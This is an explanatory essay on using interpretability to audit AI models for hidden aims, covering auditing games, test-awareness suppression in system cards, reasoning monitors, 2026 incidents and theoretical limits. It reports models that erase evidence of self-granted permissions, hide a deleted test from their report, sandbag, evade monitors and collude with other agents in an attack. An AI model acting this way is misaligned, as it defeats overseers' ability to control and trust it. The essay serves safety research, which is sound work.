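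Anthropic's own results also favour internal tools in some conditions. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) applied natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, to auditing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports a success rate of only 12 to 15% in an auditing game, though this was four to five times that of the baselines. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a set of reading notes on the work, the auditors had no access to the training data.

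Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't necessarily make it a better auditing tool. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the tool's descriptions revealed hidden knowledge, showed that a hint had misled the model, or exposed a silent fabrication. All scores improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing scores worse. Someone who trained the tool only to rebuild activations could therefore train it for too long without noticing, unless they also tested it on models with known secrets.

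### Goals planted by hand

Marks and colleagues' design, and every later version of it, depends on researchers planting a goal in the model. A goal that arose during ordinary training might be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of extra training on one narrow topic, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model's representations. Ordinary training might spread a goal more widely.

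Cywiński and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own work. For an earlier draft, they trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. They retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones, and no method then worked well on direct questions about the word.

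Later work suggests that this sensitivity is general. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and gave an auditing agent three internal tools. All three helped with racial bias, but steering lowered the agent's recovery of age bias by 0.21. Models that had learned racial bias more accurately revealed more of it, while models with gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their original conversational quality. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates tools on planted behaviours and says it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

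Anthropic accepts that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative but points out that researchers can measure what an audit covers only if they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of those models best resembles a future model with a real hidden aim. Zhong and colleagues argue that negative results are informative even if planted rules are easy to find, because a tool that fails in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

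That last argument is reasonable but has a gap. The sparse autoencoders in *Pando* and *AuditBench* came from existing collections, trained before anyone planted the behaviours. Such an autoencoder may have no feature for a newly learned rule, but could have one for an aim that was in the model all along. Planted behaviours could be easier to find with some tools and harder with others, so a ranking of tools on planted models might not hold for natural ones.

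### Looking for something that is there

Auditors in these games usually know that there is something to find. The agent in *AuditBench* had instructions to identify a planted behaviour, and every target had one. It was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. In the study of secrets, Cywiński and colleagues also told the auditors what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, random guessing would succeed half the time. An investigator of a newly trained model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and would have to decide whether any of ten suspicions was worth delaying a release.

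In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five versions of an internal Claude model. They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher who normally does such audits then had two hours to judge the five models.

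He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Coin tosses would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker, because making no errors on two harmless models is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage by the other two, but the overall report omitted it and the average scores did not reveal it. The harmless models also misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

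This game tested auditing through conversation and the models' written reasoning, without tools for reading activations, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say it would be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or one that behaved well whenever it recognised an audit. They also suspect that some of their methods for eliciting confessions worked only because of how they trained the saboteurs, though they note that the auditor also found overt sabotage by every saboteur.

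*Telling FIBS* (2026) set the false-alarm rate at 2% in advance and measured how often an activation oracle caught models lying about hidden goals. The oracle read a model's activations at the point where the model claimed to have answered truthfully. It caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven models, depending on the model, but only 18 of 282 (6%) from an eighth, which had learned to do badly at mathematics.

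Suppose these rates applied to whole models and, as in the earlier example, each model had a 10% chance of having a hidden goal. With a 6% hit rate, a clean result would lower that chance only to 9.6%, and three out of four alarms would be false. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which of the eight hit rates applied.

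## Interpretability in safety checks of frontier models

When a developer checks a new model's aims before release, nobody already knows the answer, as somebody does in an auditing game, because any aims the model has came from ordinary training. Developers publish the results in system cards, long documents that describe a model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and the remaining risks. Most of the evidence in these documents is behavioural, but since September 2025 Anthropic has also reported evidence from inside its models.

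### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

These remarks had become more common during training, so Anthropic's researchers looked for a matching change inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a version from partway through training and used it to compare the strength of features in an early version and the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that had strengthened most. In the 100 scenarios, the researchers recorded activations only while the model read the prompt, so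 these features could not reflect remarks the model had already written.

The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed to represent being in a test. Ten were dictionary features. They found the other four by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They also steered with ten random features as a control.

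| Scenarios | Model mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, most effective suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances for self-interested wrongdoing (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 8 to 9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the 100 scenarios, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, though many caused little or no misbehaviour. The random features caused none, so the misbehaviour wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. But this control is incomplete because the researchers matched the random features in strength to the other dictionary features and not to the four directions that came from prompts. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files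 without discussing whether it should.

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that even the altered model misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4. The first row of the table is weak evidence for this, since 9 and 11 failures in 100 are statistically indistinguishable. The difference on research sabotage is much larger and more convincing.

The researchers examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to find out whether the features matter without steering. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, so they seem to play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

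Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the model's improvement but not all of it. It found no growth in features for deception or secrecy, but called its experiments "far from airtight". It judged the model very likely one of the most trustworthy yet released, mainly on the basis of its behaviour. Examining the model's internals helped to show how far that behaviour could be trusted, but did not produce a list of the model's aims.

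In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda cited this experiment as a reason for his Google DeepMind team to stop aiming for near-complete understanding. He said that subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had worked, while ambitious reverse engineering had contributed nothing. This is slightly oversimplified, because a dictionary feature for fake or suspicious content also had one of the strongest effects when Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations. But he is right that nobody needed to understand the mechanism, and Anthropic says it still doesn't understand it.

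### A 24-hour check that missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, and the experiment had become routine by April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because this model was so much more capable, Anthropic added a 24-hour period in which the model had no access to internal tools for running commands and editing files while staff ran about a dozen checks. One check was an automated audit with the model's sense of being tested suppressed. Anthropic reports that the staff found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

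Employees then used the model for real work, and Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model had to submit a code change but lacked the credentials to sign it, so it searched a running program's memory for them. In another, it gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, then arranged for the evidence to be removed.

Anthropic explained why the 24-hour check had missed this behaviour. Its automated auditor has trouble faking very long working sessions, a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of real use, and many of the worst behaviours are rare. Attempts to get around restrictions, for example, appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Even at one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Interpretability tools have the same problem, because they read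 only the activations produced while the model runs.

### Explaining incidents after the fact

The tools were more useful once Anthropic had a suspicious episode to examine. The model set up its workaround to erase itself and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons tidy, which is plausible. However, features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it did so. An activation verbalizer, a network trained to describe activations in sentences, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

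In a second case, the model saw the answer to its task in a search result that Anthropic had told it not to look at. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the answer but widened the margin of error to look less suspicious. The internal readings mostly confirmed what the model had already written in its reasoning.

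Because such descriptions can include invented details, Anthropic gives them more weight when they mention the same idea at many tokens.

Developers can know that a feature is active without knowing what to do about it. According to the Astral Codex Ten overview, blocking the features for security risks made the model more aggressive. Anthropic's own results are less consistent. In the episode with the credentials, turning the "unsafe and risky code" feature up made the model refuse to continue, but turning it down also reduced the misbehaviour, because the model went back to ordinary methods. In some other episodes, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer.

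Anthropic also monitored features during training. It listed concepts in advance, such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged a transcript if a related feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups. This found real problems, including the model searching its files for the grading rules. The 1% threshold also produces many false alarms. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one.

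The company says it never trained the model on these readings, which avoids the problem Yudkowsky described with training against a detector. But the researchers had trouble using particular features to explain how training had changed the model's behaviour, because a feature's effects often changed as training went on. Searching the training data for matching phrases sometimes worked better. Hubinger's training-process transparency is still some way off.

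### What rested on internals

Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos Preview drew on internal evidence to different degrees.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Confidence claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts succeed less than half as often as with Opus 4.6 | Behaviour | High |
| In severe incidents, the model was trying to finish a task and had no unrelated hidden goal | Behaviour, supported by internal readings | "Fairly confident" |
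| The model often represents an action as a violation while taking it | Internals | Found regularly in the episodes examined |
| The model privately considers that it may be in a test in about 29% of test conversations | Internals | A new method, not yet used on earlier models |
| The model has no coherent harmful goals | Mostly behaviour | No "significant evidence" of any |

Anthropic's 29% figure counts every conversation in which at least one turn showed signs of test recognition. The activation verbalizer found such signs, most of them unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns and gave ambiguous results in another 9.4%. In real use by employees, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns, which suggests that it rarely raises false alarms in ordinary settings.

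Anthropic also built a probe for test recognition, but its results were only weakly related to the verbalizer's. At least one of the two methods is therefore inaccurate, and there are no known correct answers to show which. Anthropic considers 29% low enough that, together with its other evidence, it can understand the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably comprehensively. That conclusion depends on the verbalizer having missed little.

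In one training episode, the model deleted a test after Anthropic had instructed it not to modify any, and it did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, though the model wrote nothing about one. The sparse autoencoder showed self-aware rule breaking but nothing about a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include the concept. If so, the autoencoder can miss a concept that the model represents, which makes a clean reading hard to interpret. Anthropic noticed this gap only because the verbalizer gave a different result.

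### A worrying result and a release

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. According to the technology site All Things How, the model mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of conversations in the main audit. But when researchers suppressed its internal sense of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more than in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it.

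Examining the model's internals revealed something that conversations alone would probably have missed, and Anthropic went ahead with the release. This may have been reasonable, since suppression puts a model in an artificial state and the company had other evidence. But Anthropic had not said beforehand how large an increase would delay a release, so outsiders can't tell whether any result of this kind would have delayed it.

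Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the assessment. The model pointed out that the company had assembled it under time pressure and that questions about test recognition remained open. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post about the next release in the series, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests.

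In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that internal analysis shows the model is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, mainly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated a very low alignment risk. The *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5 and as having no new concerning properties. This comparison depends on the earlier rating being accurate. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty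 after incidents in tests of hacking ability, not to interpretability findings.

In February, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the decision to release that model, but he thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

### Probes that watch for misuse

Google DeepMind has used activation readings more routinely, to catch misuse while a model is running. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes work that led the company to put probes into public versions of Gemini. The usual alternative, having a second language model read every conversation, takes a lot of computation. A probe adds very little because it reuses activations that the first model already computes.

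The main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. This can happen when a detector averages the scores that a probe gives to each token. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 1 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.5 in a 20-token message but 0.01 in a 1,000-token document, which would be hard to tell from the score of harmless text.

One remedy is a moving average, which at each token keeps 90% of its previous value and adds 10% of the new score. It reaches 0.65 after the ten harmful tokens, however long the document is. Other designs learn which tokens to weight most heavily.

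These probes show that reading activations can be practical at the scale of a commercial product. Their task is much easier than verifying a model's goals, though, because developers can write down what a dangerous request looks like and collect thousands of examples. The same paper cites research in which probes detected deceptive intent, but developers have no confirmed examples of a frontier model's hidden aims to train a probe on.

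### Written reasoning as a substitute

Many developers follow a model's thinking mainly through its chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer or act, rather than through its activations. Another model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. This is inexpensive, and the text is already in readable language. It works only if the model does its important reasoning in writing and doesn't disguise it.

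Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 show how much a monitor can depend on reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor set to flag about 1% of harmless transcripts. The model succeeded in at most 1.5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and Anthropic attributed even those successes to mistakes by the monitor. The success rate was 43% when the monitor couldn't read the reasoning.

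OpenAI had made monitoring its models' reasoning central to its safety work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating and better able to control what it writes. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

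The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that apparently does more of the computation inside the network instead of in the text. If so, training the model to write more openly might not fully reverse the decline in how much its written reasoning reveals, because part of that decline comes from the design.

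OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

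The decline in monitorability makes that last figure harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves 200 times and a monitor catches 80% of the cases, there will be 160 flags. If the next model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40%, there will be 80. Some of the fall in Astra's flags is probably real, given the other tests, but the number of flags isn't enough to determine how much.

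OpenAI released Astra with monitoring of all external use that involves tools. It also concluded that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. The overview reports no finding from Astra's activations, so OpenAI's stated basis for the release was behaviour, monitoring and restrictions on access.

Anthropic disclosed that an incident during development could have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning text. It still describes that text as generally readable and a good guide to the model's actions.

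### The incidents of 2026

The year's security incidents tested these methods outside the laboratory. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before any monitoring at OpenAI had identified the attackers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

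METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated afterwards and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

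METR based that conclusion about the agents' aims on what the agents did and wrote. Nobody has made clear whether any method that looks at model internals gave a warning, or whether investigators examined the agents' activations at all. The written evidence was unusually rich because the agents had to communicate in text to cooperate, and a single agent would have left much less. Nanda had argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers are well suited to establishing what a model did and why after someone catches it doing something alarming, whether or not they have access to its internals.

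On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had applied internal methods to Mythos 5 before its release, but it is unclear whether they pointed to this risk.

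These breaches complicate the suppression experiments, which start from the concern that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In a hacking test, the model is told to attack, so it may act more boldly if it believes it is being tested. If the test is accidentally connected to real systems, that belief makes the model more dangerous. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but the possibility means that detecting a model's recognition of a test doesn't have the same implication in every setting.

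OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety check changing a release. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October because of how the model behaved in internal tests, where it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

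## Theoretical limits on what inspection can prove

Better tools might close some of the gaps in the safety checks of 2026. According to several theoretical arguments, other gaps would remain because of the nature of explanations or of neural networks. Most of these arguments give reasons to doubt that inspection can prove a model has no hidden aim. It doesn't necessarily follow that inspection can't find a hidden aim when there is one.

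### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, which implies that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

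The group first searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR perfectly by itself, and found 85 such circuits. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations and kept every set of labels that fitted the activations. The average circuit had about 536 valid sets, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out each intermediate step. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

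For example, one first-layer neuron in a circuit from a similar network has three ranges of activation, so the label depends on the threshold the researcher chooses to separate 0 from 1.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with the line at −0.003 | Value with the line at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

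The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cutoff and "neither" with the higher one. The neuron beside it has the same ambiguity, so a researcher can call the first "not both" and the second "neither", or the reverse. The output neuron can also be read as either inverting the value of one neuron in the previous layer or combining the values of two. The group lists 24 readings of this circuit, all of which give the right answer for every input.

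When the group started from circuits, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered the number, but going beyond four operations did not noticeably lower it further. This gives some hope that language models, which learn a great many tasks, have fewer competing explanations. But the group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

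Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, since one extra neuron is hardly evidence that an explanation is false. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for every internal state of the network. In the XOR example, this would reject both "not both" and "neither", because each merges two ranges that the neuron keeps apart. The explanation would instead be that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar rule, but they haven't shown that it would leave only one explanation.

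Researchers also need to limit how they translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, researchers can match practically any network to any algorithm. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the proof roughly assumes that the network solves the task, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and has layers that are close to one-to-one, so that different activations stay different. Under these conditions, a complicated translation can recover the network's input from its activations and then perform the algorithm's steps itself.

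Sutter and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem. They took language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, and matched them perfectly to an algorithm for that task.

Allowing only linear translations, which treat features as directions, removes this problem, but the explanation then depends on the network storing information that way, and some known features are exceptions. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to allow. They did find that simpler translations sufficed for models that had trained longer, so a translation's complexity may indicate how well an algorithm fits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that the standard test gives only a yes or a no, which makes partial explanations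 hard to grade.

These results mean that passing an intervention test doesn't prove researchers have found the network's one true algorithm. A probe can still be useful for detection without a unique explanation behind it. But when researchers can test only some inputs, there is a danger that two explanations may agree on all of those and disagree on others. Drori's circuits, for example, failed once both names in the sentence had the same gender.

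### Certificates for a stand-in network

Researchers often interpret a sparse autoencoder or transcoder in place of the model itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) offers a way to certify how closely such a substitute follows the model. Despite its title, the paper does not prove any impossibility result about this practice.

One method records a model's activations at one layer for a sentence and several paraphrases, then draws a box around them in the space of possible activations. A stand-in for the model is "δ-equivalent" to it on that box if, at every point inside, no number in the stand-in's output differs from the model's by more than δ. Because the box contains infinitely many points, the method calculates limits on the difference that hold for all of them at once.

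Whenever the procedure certifies a value of δ, the certificate is provably correct. However, the procedure can fail to certify a stand-in that is in fact close, because the calculated limits may be too loose. The calculation is practical, taking a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

The same limits can guarantee that a feature remains among the strongest. Suppose an auditor reads only the top two features, and that within the box feature A ranges from 8 to 10, B from 5 to 7 and C from 3 to 6. A is guaranteed to stay in the top two because neither B nor C can reach 8, but B could drop out if A and C both exceed 5 at a point where B falls to 5.

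In five small open models, Ladner and Althoff then searched the boxes for activations that changed the top 20 features as much as possible. When the paraphrases differed by one synonym, GPT-2's autoencoder kept roughly eight or nine of its top 20 features at the worst layer. It kept about two when a language model reworded the whole sentence. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable, keeping about 16 after a synonym change.

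In one example, the sentence was a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online, and a paraphrase replaced "someone" with "somebody". The researchers found a point in the resulting box where all four biology-related features had dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor relying on those features would have missed the request.

However, a box around several paraphrases also contains activations that none of them, and perhaps no sentence, produces. The search is therefore weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve by rewording a request. Some changes in features may also correctly reflect changes in the model, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases.

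Retraining the autoencoder for certification cut the certified error by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. But in one set of these runs the median certified error was still about 50, while the paraphrases typically moved the activations there by no more than about 0.7. The researchers could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. They certified each layer separately, and their boxes were too small to combine the results into a guarantee for the whole model.

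Ladner and Althoff show that today's dictionaries come without strong guarantees, but not that stronger guarantees are impossible. They also do not show that detectors fail on real text, which can only be settled by measuring hit rates. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that even a perfect certificate would not solve the problem of features missing from the dictionary.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

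If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP layers.

Running a network that finds the largest of four numbers on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the network works, in which the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 40. If the largest number is 50 and the others are at most 40, the others hardly affect the output. The proof can therefore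 assume the worst case for all of them together instead of checking them one by one.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing about the network's insides | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only sequences with at most three different numbers | How the attention head's contributions add up | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | Larger numbers get far more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

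The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. These unexplained parts are mostly small and partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this cancellation unless someone explains why it happens. In one case, simplifying each of four matrices separately produced only small errors, but the worst possible combination of them was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

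The same thing could happen across the layers of a large model. In a hypothetical model with 50 layers that could each enlarge an error by 10%, the worst-case error would be about 117 times the original. This is an extrapolation, since Gross and colleagues studied only single-layer networks, but they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. Testing every input is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 quintillion four-token sequences.

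More accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees for proofs of the same length, so the method is useful for judging explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. Its successors include a 2026 technique, cited by Ladner and Althoff, that finds circuits in image networks with provable guarantees.

Hidden aims pose two further difficulties. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncovered, and a rare behaviour could occur only in those. A proof also needs a formal statement of what it proves. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a formal definition of "never deceives its users".

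For now, these obstacles rule out formal guarantees about a large model's aims. They don't affect detection, which needs no proof. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which would allow conclusions about larger networks, but without certainty.

### Showing that nothing is there

In May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda criticised an argument he had once accepted. The argument is that a sufficiently capable deceptive AI can say whatever its examiners want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations, so interpretability offers a realistic path, perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards.

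Nanda accepted that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but objected that people were holding them to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Superposition and errors in dictionaries limit what researchers can conclude even if a model isn't trying to hide anything. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out a deception circuit. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

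One reply was that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part alone and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda thought this plausible under a strict enough definition of understanding, but doubted that current methods meet one. A dictionary's reconstruction might carry extra information in the exact strengths of its features, or the features' labels might be slightly wrong. With current methods, the model would probably also lose much of its ability, as GPT-4 did when it ran on a dictionary's reconstruction.

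He argued for continuing interpretability research because it gives evidence whose errors differ from those of behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of models with a hidden aim and internal checks miss 50%. If the errors are independent, only 10% of these models pass both. If the internal checks catch only models that the behavioural tests also catch, 20% still get through.

Real errors are probably somewhere in between. A model that recognises a test and never considers its hidden aim would pass both kinds of check, because the aim would appear in neither its activations nor its answers. But developers put a lot of training into making a model's answers sound friendly, and usually train its activations only indirectly. One respondent to Nanda concluded that internal evidence may be more useful for commercial models than it seems in auditing games, where the planted models'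 answers have had less of this training.

Nanda gave a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. His claim that neither kind of method will reach it against superintelligence is a forecast, not a theorem, and he said he wasn't very confident in it. New training methods could make the forecast wrong, as could large numbers of AI researchers with time to inspect every feature. If he is right, interpretability can't certify that a model is safe, but it can still improve the odds of catching an unsafe one.

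### Predicting a system faster than it runs

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between. Some systems may have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn their future state is to let them run. These systems are called computationally irreducible, and ecosystems are a common example.

Some sceptics of interpretability argue that large networks resemble biological systems more than designed machines, and that an AI acting in a complicated environment would be computationally irreducible for the same reasons as an ecosystem. Predicting its behaviour from its internals would then take at least as much computation as running it in that exact environment. They cite the Human Brain Project, a costly European effort to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards, as a warning. They favour simpler safeguards that don't depend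 on detailed predictions, such as limiting what an AI can do.

The first weakness is that nobody has proved irreducibility for trained networks in general, so it is only an analogy here. Some networks do have shortcuts. For example, the proof about a network that finds the largest of four numbers guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input. Frontier models may lack such shortcuts, but that would need separate evidence.

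The argument also concerns exact predictions, and safety often needs much less precision. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, yet its pressure is easy to predict. The sceptics accept rough predictions of this kind but expect them to come from general theories of AI behaviour, such as game theory. They give no strong reason why a rough measure couldn't come from inside the network, as the output of a probe for dangerous requests does.

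Developers can inspect a model while it runs. Neuroscientists don't have this kind of access to a brain, so the Human Brain Project is a weaker precedent than it looks. A monitor that reads activations doesn't have to predict far ahead if it can raise an alarm before the model acts.

The argument is stronger for an AI that works for months, because it will meet situations nobody foresaw, and its aims may matter only in those situations. Behavioural tests done in advance have the same difficulty, so this is no reason to prefer them. If large models are irreducible, nobody can guarantee in advance everything they will do, but monitors could still detect trouble as it arises.

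## The pace of interpretability against the pace of AI

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and others in the field now use the phrase. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Checking this would require measuring both, ideally in the same unit.

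### How old the explained models were

Time is the easiest thing to measure. The table lists the largest model that researchers had studied with each method and how old that model was when they published. The one entry not yet discussed is from Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, who traced how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their explanation held only partly when they changed the letters.

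| Published | Method | Model | Age of the model | What the method explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Circuits read by hand | InceptionV1 | 5.5 years | Selected groups of neurons |
| November 2022 | Circuit for one sentence pattern | GPT-2 small | Nearly 4 years | 87% of one behaviour |
| May 2023 | Automatic neuron labels | GPT-2 XL | 3.5 years | About 1.7% of neurons |
| July 2023 | Circuit for multiple-choice answers | Chinchilla | 16 months | Part of one behaviour |
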